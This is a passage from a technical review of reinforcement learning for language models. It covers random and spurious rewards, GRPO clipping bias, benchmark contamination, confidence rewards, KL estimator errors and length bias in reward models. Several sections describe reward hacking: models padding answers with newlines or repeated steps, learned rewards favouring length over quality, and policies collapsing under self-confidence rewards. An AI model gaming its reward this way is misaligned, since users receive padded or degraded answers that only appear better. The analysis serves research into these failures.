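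Variety of meaning fell from 0.220 in the base model to between 0.186 and 0.193 in every trained model, and MARA was no better than RLOO. A likely reason is that MARA's target makes individual texts, rather than ideas, equally probable, so an idea with a thousand good phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. This hardly matters in the 1-or-2 task, because changing the final digit turns a text ending in 1 into a text ending in 2.

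The bonus may also make responses longer in open-ended writing. Longer texts usually have much lower probability under the base model, so among responses above the threshold, MARA tends to give higher rewards to longer ones. The published comparison doesn't include response length, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

### MARA in molecule design

The last test used a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined a simulated estimate of how well the molecule binds to a protein, two measures of how suitable it is as a drug, and another program's check of whether chemists could make it. A program computes this reward, but nobody knows in advance which molecules score best. The KL penalty keeps the strings chemically valid. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a leading algorithm for the task, and allowed each run 10,000 reward calculations.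 In the harder version of the task, the recipe for making the molecule could use only one common type of reaction.

| | Reward threshold | Good molecules found, REINVENT | Good molecules found, MARA | Clusters, REINVENT | Clusters, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reaction | 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 | 67 ± 3 | 59 ± 8 |
| Any reaction | 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 | 7 ± 1 | 6 ± 1 |
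| One reaction type | 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 | 35 ± 1 | 36 ± 3 |
| One reaction type | 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 | 8 ± 1 | 8 ± 1 |

The counts are averages over five runs and include only distinct molecules whose reward exceeded the threshold. The number of clusters measures how many clearly different structures these molecules cover. MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules, but its molecules didn't cover a wider range of structures. The gain depended on how heavily the algorithm weighted the reward. These figures come from the lowest of three weights. At the middle weight, REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons.

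*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports much larger gains for IPS on tasks with the same names. The count rose from 418 to 1,580 with any reaction allowed and a threshold of 0.85, and from 1 to 1,478 with one reaction type and a threshold of 0.80. These gains can't be compared with MARA's because the experiments used a different protein, combined the parts of the reward with a different formula, and allowed only 5,000 reward calculations in the harder task.

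## Rewards that carry no outside information

Suppose a program flips a coin for each response and gives a reward of 1 for heads, without reading the response. Every policy has the same average reward. With a KL penalty, the target distribution is the base model, because a reward that is equal on average for all outputs cancels out of the formula. Without a penalty, the average update should be zero. Accuracy may drift by chance within a single run, but if it moves in the same direction across many runs, the optimizer is causing the change.

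### Random, format-only and wrong-answer rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. They trained it using GRPO without a KL penalty and compared several rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

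| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer is the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches the majority answer, on problems where the majority was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format only | it puts something in the box that the prompt requests for the final answer | 13.8 |

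On the AIME 2024 competition, the random, wrong-answer and format-only rewards each raised accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 15 for the correct-answer reward. Most of this gain disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. There, the rewards other than the correct-answer one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Only the random reward carries no information. The format-only reward has a known target, much like the keyword reward, and teaches the model to present its answers properly. Before training, a program could extract an answer from only 78.9% of responses. If the other responses had been right as often as these, fixing the format alone would have added about 13 points, close to what the format-only reward achieved. Shao and colleagues suggest that the wrong-answer reward helps partly because many wrong answers are nearly right, so rewarding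 them reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound.

The random reward's gain is harder to explain. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so on average a random reward pushes correct responses down as strongly as it pushes them up. The gain therefore can't be explained simply by the model producing many correct responses for the reward to reinforce. Nor did the gain depend on a 50% chance of reward. With a 0.1% chance, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a rewarded one, yet accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points.

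### Why other models did not gain

Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses and then predicted the code's output, since it had no way to run it. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses with code and 28.0% on those without. Training on the random, wrong-answer or format-only reward raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more.

If code worked equally well on the problems the model had been solving in words, a complete switch to code would add 11.5 points, about half of the random reward's gain. Other habits probably contributed too, because rewarding the model for avoiding repetition also improved its accuracy.

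Shao and colleagues directly tested the effect of the model's habit of writing code. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Rewarding responses that contained the word "python" led the model to write code in more than 99% of responses within 20 steps, and accuracy also improved. When they required responses to avoid the word, the format-only reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Writing code therefore explains the gain from the format-only reward much better than the gain from the wrong-answer reward.

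The team trained eight more models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo2 families. With rewards unrelated to correctness, the Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Several of them never wrote code, so training had no such habit to amplify. Amplifying a common habit improves accuracy only if the habit leads to more correct answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its responses, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without.

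### How clipping can favor likely outputs

This leaves the question of why random rewards would amplify a habit at all. Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping. Let R be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Let A be the advantage, which in GRPO is the response's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For each token, GRPO maximizes the smaller of two quantities:

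R · A and clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) · A

The clip function replaces any R below 0.8 with 0.8 and any R above 1.2 with 1.2. With random rewards, this has the following effects:

1. When A is positive, the update raises the token's probability, but it stops doing so once R exceeds 1.2.
2. When A is negative, the update lowers the token's probability, but it stops doing so once R falls below 0.8.
3. While R is between 0.8 and 1.2, both kinds of update apply, and they cancel on average because the rewards are random.
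4. Above 1.2 only the downward updates remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so the average update pushes R back towards the permitted range.

The clipping rule is the same for all tokens, but it affects likely and rare ones differently because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit its upper limit, so clipping never pushes it down, but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. The upper limit is likewise out of reach for every token that starts above 0.83. A token that starts at 0.02, by contrast, is pushed down if it rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016. Over many batches, likely tokens should become more likely at the expense of rare ones.

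Clipping can have an effect only if the optimizer makes several updates on the same batch, because R is exactly 1 during the first update. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch. They then removed clipping in three ways. Two adjusted the batch sizes so that each batch had only one update, and accuracy stayed roughly flat. These runs also had an eighth as many updates, so the models may have changed less for that reason alone. The third kept all the updates and deleted the clipping from the code. Results varied widely between random seeds, with no meaningful improvement on average but high accuracy in some runs.

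Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare optimizers on the same model. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and whether it rose or fell under GRPO depended on the seed. In a separate test with two equally good options and no language model, GRPO favored the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. These results are good evidence that GRPO is biased towards likely outputs, but weaker evidence that the bias improves performance in mathematics, since accuracy fell in one of the GRPO runs.

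### The dispute over clipping

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping bias and say the gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with similar settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose in runs without clipping and sometimes fell in runs with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes.

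This calculation is less decisive than it looks because the ordinary part is noise that averages to zero. Over n independent updates, the total noise grows in proportion to √n, while a steady bias grows in proportion to n. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise in each update would therefore equal the total noise after about 290 updates, fewer than the original runs contained. The real bias may be much smaller, so the training runs are better evidence than this calculation.

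Both teams found that clipping reduces variety. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the policy's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of sampled tokens increased only with clipping. GRPO with clipping can therefore make a model's outputs less varied even when the reward contains no information. Whether this improves accuracy depends on which responses the model concentrates on, and Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when entropy rose and when it fell.

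Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from mislabeled responses. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, perfect labels would give the correct ones a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random labels reduce this total by n(G − n)/G on average, and when most responses are correct, this reduction shrinks as n grows. That may explain why training is steadier for strong models. But the average reduction equals the full total, so the remaining advantage averages zero, which gives no reason for strong models' accuracy to rise.

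### Contaminated benchmarks and weak baselines

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the MATH-500 problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

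Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly damaged it. The result supports contamination as an explanation, but the new problems are also a different type from those in MATH-500. They are long arithmetic expressions, and a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with them.

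Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. But it stopped using code when they reworded the problems. The model may have memorized types of problem and ways of solving them, as well as particular answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the gains because random rewards also helped a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the updates became unstable. But they acknowledge that both this model's base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. They argue more convincingly from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated but gained much less. Contamination is therefore probably not enough to produce the gains,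 but it could still be necessary.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains in Qwen models to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. However, it treats any question that the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of the conclusion.

The other main objection is that the gains were measured from too low a starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most had underreported the accuracy of the untrained model. Other evaluations put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500 instead of 49%. Measured from there, the random reward's final score of 70.8% would be a gain of only about 7 points. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score by as much as the untrained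 model's. Chandak and colleagues agreed that one should ideally evaluate both models the same way, but said that to their knowledge the trained models were not available.

Shao and colleagues' own tests with prompts strengthen the objection. The untrained model was evidently capable of much higher accuracy than it reached with the default prompt. Adding a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised its accuracy by 19.4 points to 68.8%, nearly as large a gain as training with the random reward produced.

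### Rewarding the model's own confidence

A random reward ignores the response. A confidence reward depends on the response and has an exact formula, but it uses only the model's own probabilities, so it has no external standard of correctness. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four such rewards, each averaged over the tokens in a response:

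- **Self-certainty** measures how far the probabilities for the next token are from uniform.
- **Token entropy** is the negative of the entropy of those probabilities.
- **Trajectory entropy** is the log-probability of the token that the model wrote.
- **Probability disparity** is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens.

All four increase as the model becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. The best-scoring policy is therefore known in advance, and it is a collapsed one. Take a simplified trajectory reward equal to the log-probability of the whole text under the current policy. With a KL penalty, the objective is

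J(π) = Σ π(y) · log π(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / base(y) )

which rearranges to

J(π) = (1 − β) · Σ π(y) · log π(y) + β · Σ π(y) · log base(y)

For any β between 0 and 1, both sums reach their maximum when the policy always writes the base model's most probable text. The penalty determines which text the policy produces, but it preserves variety only when β exceeds 1. Averaging the reward and the penalty over tokens gives the same result if all texts have the same length.

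Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench v5. Ordinary GRPO, with rewards from running the programs on test cases, reached 15.4% after 100 steps. The next table gives results for the confidence rewards with 16 responses per prompt.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy, no penalty | Final length, no penalty | Final accuracy, β = 0.005 | Final length, β = 0.005 |
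|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 607 tokens | 13.0% | 1,460 tokens |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 8,100 tokens | 12.7% | 1,038 tokens |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% | 13.9% | 8,000 tokens | 14.2% | 1,170 tokens |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3% | 8,180 tokens | 14.1% | 1,170 tokens |

Every reward produced an early peak and then a collapse. Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at first. Under self-certainty they shrank to a few hundred, while under the other three they grew to nearly the limit of 8,192 and became almost deterministic. With 8 or 12 responses per prompt, these three also led to short responses. (Jin and colleagues' main comparison has all four rewards producing responses of about 1,000 tokens or fewer by step 100, which is hard to reconcile with the longer runs in the table.)

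The KL penalty mostly changed the form of the collapse rather than preventing it. With the penalty, all four rewards led to short responses, and final accuracy rose slightly for two rewards and fell for token entropy. For self-certainty, the apparent improvement in accuracy from 9.3% to 13.0% compares step 200 without the penalty to step 80 with it. Responses were 1,460 tokens long at step 80 with the penalty and fell below 1,000 tokens by step 90 without it, which suggests that the penalty delayed the collapse only briefly. On the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the penalty again slowed the collapse without substantially improving final accuracy.

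The early gains probably arose because confidence correlates with correctness before training. Shortening responses could also have helped, because at an average of 7,300 tokens, many must have hit the length limit before finishing. But training raised confidence in right and wrong solutions alike, which made the reward steadily less useful. The model reached 15.1% when Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to test-case rewards at step 50, but only 12.0% when they switched at step 105.

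The experiments also included a random reward. In a run with a longer response limit, the small model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench v5 with this reward, compared with 14.5% for the best confidence reward and 18.5% for test-case rewards. Qwen3-4B was an exception, scoring higher with self-certainty (41.5%) than with test-case rewards (34.6%), and the lead lasted to the end of training. The two rewards were about equal on the newer LiveCodeBench v6, so the advantage may be narrow.

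### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

A KL penalty can also fail because the code does not implement it correctly. Training programs have to estimate the divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study the two most common estimates. For each sampled token, let r be its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

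K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

Both estimates average to the correct KL divergence, because r averages 1 over the policy's samples. K3 usually varies less. But training uses the gradient of the divergence, and a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. The gradient depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number or adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

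| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

When K1 is used in the loss, its gradient averages zero for any β, so it adds noise without pulling the policy back toward the base model. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, gives a token-by-token gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(base ‖ π), which has a different target distribution.

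K3 in the reward is so harmful because it penalizes tokens that training has made rarer, though it is meant to preserve the base model's variety. Suppose training has made a token ten times rarer than it was in the base model, so r = 10. K1 is −2.3, and subtracting this negative penalty gives the token a bonus that helps it recover. K3 is 6.7, so the token loses reward and becomes rarer still.

Shah and colleagues tested these versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with correct rewards. K1 in the loss made Qwen unstable at two of the four values of β and Llama at three. Configurations with unbiased gradients performed better on mathematics and also on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of training. These results apply when each update uses samples from the current policy. When the samples come from an older policy,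 none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient, although a KL penalty can still stabilize training.

### Random rewards as a control

*Spurious Rewards* recommends in its lay summary using runs with uninformative rewards as controls for other experiments. Such a run measures how much the score can rise for a particular model, benchmark and optimizer when the reward carries no information about the answers. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is not enough to show that a new training method's reward taught the model anything.

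The difference between the correct reward's 29.1 points and the random reward's 21.4 does not isolate the effect of correctness, because the two rewards changed the model differently. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose sharply at first, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. The optimizer's bias may also differ between the two runs, because clipping depends on how far the probabilities move, which depends on the reward.

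Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a method will train safely on an informative reward. REINFORCE passed it in the two-option case but collapsed into repetition under the keyword reward.

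## Response length as the reward

A token count is about as simple as a reward can be. It is relevant to learned preference rewards because language models tend to write longer answers after training on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on learned rewards and then trained the same models, on the same prompts, with a reward that measured only length. The two kinds of reward did about equally well on the paper's measure of answer quality.

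### Three sets of preferences

The team used three datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, and people chose the better answer in each. Stack has pairs of answers from technical StackExchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD consists of conversations with no human judgments. A language model wrote both responses, and the one prompted to be unhelpful counts as worse.

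For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model, then used PPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been fine-tuned on worked examples of following instructions. PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### Gains at a fixed length

Reward could have risen because answers improved or because they got longer. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared each group's average reward before and after training. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

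Suppose 80% of a base model's answers are short, with reward 0, and 20% are long, with reward 1. After training, 20% are short, with reward 0.1, and 80% are long, with reward 1.1. The average reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, but the reward for answers of a given length has risen by only 0.1. On this accounting, 14% of the gain came from better answers at a fixed length and 86% from the shift towards long ones.

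In the real experiments, the share of the reward gain achieved at a fixed length was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share is probably higher partly because the base model's answers were already close to the length limit, so writing more could add little reward.

The WebGPT figure is less solid because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so many groups had almost nothing to compare. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15%, 19% and 57%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on two of the three collections. The method also doesn't separate length from whatever usually comes with it, so if a useful feature makes an answer longer and earns it more reward, that counts as a gain from length.

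### A reward that only counts tokens

The length-only reward for an answer y was

r(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

where L is a target length that the team chose: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and one twice as long earns 0. Nothing else about the answer matters.

Singhal and colleagues judged quality with AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The annotators compared each trained model's answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with the average answer length in brackets. The method in the last row involves no training and simply keeps the longest of eight answers from the base model.

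| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight base-model answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, the standard error is about two points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. A reward model trained on thousands of preferences produced no measurably greater improvement than a formula that does not depend on the answer's content.

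Length alone doesn't explain the simulated annotators' preferences in the last row. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the average answer from the length-only policy, yet it did no better than an ordinary base-model answer.

Answers of equal length earn equal reward, so a policy trained perfectly on length alone would write, at each length, exactly what the base model writes at that length. Picking the longest of eight answers also selects only on length, so the two methods should produce answers of similar quality at similar lengths. But PPO won 8 to 12 points more on two collections, so it must have changed something the reward did not specify.

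Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding and so forces the policy to learn more descriptive writing. The third row supports the claim about padding, since most of the benefit on WebGPT and RLCD disappeared without the penalty. But at the optimum the penalty only preserves the base model's writing, so it can't explain an improvement over it. Alternatively, PPO may have made the policy favor more likely and therefore less erratic text, as clipped updates seem to do even with random rewards. A run with a random reward would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

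Knowing the target length also reveals a failure of the optimizer. Without a KL penalty, the best policy on RLCD would write answers of exactly 120 tokens, but the trained policy averaged 163. This may be because training cut answers off at 156 tokens, while the tests allowed 256. An answer cut off during training still earned a reward of 0.7, well above what the base model's short answers earned, so the policy could have converged on never stopping.

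### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, discarding overlong answers, and rescaling the rewards. All four led to lower reward than standard PPO, and answers were still longer than the base model's. Penalizing length and discarding long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all.

On WebGPT, the extra length made little difference to the simulated annotators. Rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the annotators still preferred the shorter answers to those from standard PPO 49% of the time. But on RLCD, every modified version of PPO lost to the standard one, winning between 41% and 44% of comparisons.

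Since these changes mostly didn't address the cause, the team turned to the reward models. The next table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs, with the correlation between its reward and answer length in brackets. "Balanced" means the team removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. "Mismatched pairs" means they added examples in which a poor answer to the right question beats a good answer to a different question.

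| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard reward model | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

The preference data favor longer answers only slightly, but the reward models depend heavily on length. A likely reason is that length is easier to learn than most other qualities of a good answer. When Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence during training, it stayed low for most pairs, and nearly all of the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favored the longer answer.

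The balanced Stack reward model produced the best result in the study. Training with PPO on this reward model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the base model's 203, and they beat the standard PPO answers in 57% of comparisons. Balancing did not help on the other datasets. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

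### A biased reward or a biased judge

One reading of these experiments is that the learned rewards mostly measured length. Another is that longer answers were better, or at least that the judges also favoured them. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be legitimate to optimize, because longer answers can be more informative, and that their simulated annotators may be biased towards it. The experiments had no gold reward to show which reading is correct.

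The first reading is much stronger for WebGPT. The reward rose almost entirely through length, the reward model had almost no signal left once length was removed, and the annotators were indifferent to a cut of 100 tokens. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory before training. Afterwards it gave a long paragraph that included the suggestion that some people simply choose to stay in one position. Training improved the answer in another of the paper's examples. The untrained model said that a magnet would separate paper cups from plastic cups, while the trained one correctly said that it would separate iron nails from aluminum nails.

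On Stack, choosing the longest base-model answer won 57% of the time, which gives some support to the second reading. But the shorter answers from the balanced reward model did even better, so even on Stack the judges were responding to something besides length.

The bias also depends on what people are judging. A reward model trained on harmlessness had a slightly negative correlation with length, about −0.3, and PPO on it did not make answers longer. This makes sense, because a brief refusal is usually harmless. The outputs eventually became strange anyway, so that reward had some other shortcut. The length bias also persisted under a different algorithm. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, lengthened answers on all three collections.

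### How later reward models handle length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, try to separate length from quality while training the reward model. Their model has two outputs, Q for quality and H for length. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, and training also minimizes

| corr(Q, length) | − corr(H, length)

This pushes everything related to length into H and leaves Q uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only Q.

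*ODIN* plots an evaluator's score for each policy against the policy's average answer length, over many training settings. This allows methods to be compared at equal length, which is fairer than comparing a single win rate. Strengthening the KL penalty shortened answers but lowered their scores. Narrowing PPO's clipping range raised scores by about 2.5 points. A tuned length penalty also helped, but less than the two-output reward model.

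Requiring zero correlation between reward and length has a drawback if some questions deserve long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data and using two outputs to separate out length both lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences. On prompts where annotators favored the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

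Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to avoid this by having GPT-4o-mini make answers longer or shorter while keeping their meaning. They then checked whether the rewrites reversed a reward model's ranking. For 47% of pairs, most of the rewrites did. The sample included only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so this figure does not estimate the rate for preference data in general. They then trained reward models on the reversed pairs, together with pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content.

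Their main test uses pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people on 25% of these, a reimplementation of *ODIN* on 46%, and the two fully retrained versions on 49% and 51%. Chance is 50%, so these scores are better evidence that the models had stopped favoring length than that they had learned to recognize quality. Policies trained on the new rewards improved. In comparisons that adjust for length, the better policy won 37% of the time against a stronger reference model, compared with 19% for the original reward and 12% for *ODIN*. The *ODIN* result should be treated with some caution because a competing team reimplemented the method on a small base model.

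Current reward models are still sensitive to length, but they often penalize long answers instead of favoring them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. None of the five models ranked the two correct versions above the incorrect one equally often, as an unbiased model would. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but ranked the correct answer higher far more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long answers, ranked padded correct answers below short incorrect ones too often.

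Fein and colleagues largely corrected both errors after training. They averaged the model's internal representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from every representation before computing the reward. This did not reduce accuracy on the concise answers.

The 2023 finding that a learned reward is mostly a preference for long answers therefore no longer holds in its original form, but length can still outweigh correctness. Explicit rules don't automatically avoid this problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, models also wrote longer responses when training scored them against written checklists. In the study it cites, 90% of the checklist weight went to items that a response had to include, and longer responses satisfied more of them.

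### A length penalty beside a correctness reward

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering, which is slow and expensive. Developers often add a length penalty to the reward for a correct answer. The reward then has two terms with known targets, correctness and length.

Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics with a fixed penalty of this kind. The penalty for a response is

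P = σ( (length − average length) / standard deviation )

where σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and the average and standard deviation come from the other responses to the same problem. After about 150 steps, accuracy on the training problems collapsed while the responses kept shrinking. The test scores for this run are much less dramatic, at 88.8% on MATH-500 compared with 92.8% for the untrained model, so they probably come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

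If correct answers earn 1 and the penalty's weight α is below 1, every correct response outscores every incorrect one, however long it is. One might therefore expect the penalty to act only as a tie-breaker. It doesn't, because a model has to decide how much to write before it knows whether it will succeed. Suppose that on a hard problem a long attempt succeeds with probability q and a short one never does. Giving up early earns more on average whenever

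q < α · ( P_long − P_short )

The penalties for responses one standard deviation above and below the average length differ by about 0.46. With α close to 1, the best policy abandons any problem it would solve less than about 46% of the time.

GRPO makes this worse. When every response in a group is wrong, the rewards are −αP, which GRPO normalizes to

advantage = −( P − average P ) / ( standard deviation of P )

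The weight α has canceled, so on problems the model never solves, even a tiny length penalty produces updates as large as those for correctness. These updates all push the model towards shorter incorrect responses.

The results fit this account. In a version of the model trained without any protection for hard problems, accuracy was 96% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 7% on the hardest. Feng and colleagues make α depend on the share of correct responses in the group, ρ:

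α = 1 − cos( πρ/2 )

The difficulty adjustment is 1 when every response is correct, about 0.29 when half are, and 0 when none is, so there is no pressure to shorten responses when all of them are wrong. They also start each response with up to 512 tokens from the untrained model and phase this out over 100 steps. With both measures, the model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 using less than half as many tokens as before. It scored 80.2% without the difficulty adjustment and 90.2% without the untrained model's openings, so the adjustment mattered more.

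### Padding under a reward for longer reasoning

Some developers have the opposite problem, a model that explains too little. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained three-billion-parameter vision-language models to answer questions about charts. Besides rewarding correct answers and proper format, they gave each response a length reward of 1 if it had between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 otherwise.

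In some runs, the model padded its responses with newline characters or repeated the same step. This usually happened early in training and could cause a permanent collapse. Like the keyword reward, the length reward can be satisfied by many different texts, and optimization determines which of them the model learns to produce. Small models that rarely wrote out their reasoning could produce newlines much more easily than 150 tokens of sensible explanation.

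To fix this, Sinha and colleagues gave half the length reward at 100 tokens, so that responses could grow gradually, and none to responses with more than five newlines in a row. They don't report how often the padding occurred, so the case shows only that it can happen.

### An output cap that works as a penalty

Length can also affect a reward that has no length term. Nearly every training run limits response length, and a response that reaches the limit before giving its answer usually receives no reward.

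Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. At the start, 62% to 68% of attempts reached the 8,192-token limit. They compared three rewards, each with three random seeds. The first rewarded only an exact match with the reference answer. The second gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third also gave at least 0.1 to any properly formatted answer.

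None of the rewards included length, yet all three made attempts shorter early in training. Under the two partial-credit rewards, the share of attempts that hit the limit fell to about 1% for every seed. In the longest run with word overlap alone, the average attempt fell from 6.6 searches to 3.4 and from 6,435 tokens to 3,694. In the longest run with the exact-match reward, attempts shrank and then grew again, ending at 6,031 tokens with 36% still cut off.

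If c is the share of attempts that the limit cuts off and s is the average score of those that finish, then

average reward = (1 − c) · s

Finishing one more attempt earns s on average, so the pressure to be brief depends on how highly the reward scores finished answers. Early in training, the three rewards averaged 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113, in the order described above, although the model gave almost the same number of exactly correct answers in each case. With exact matching, most finished answers earned the same zero as unfinished ones, so finishing rarely increased the reward.

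The correlations offer mixed support:

| Quantities compared over training | Partial-credit rewards | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share cut off and share with no valid answer | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Average reward and share cut off | −0.44 to −0.52 | −0.50, −0.38 and −0.20 |

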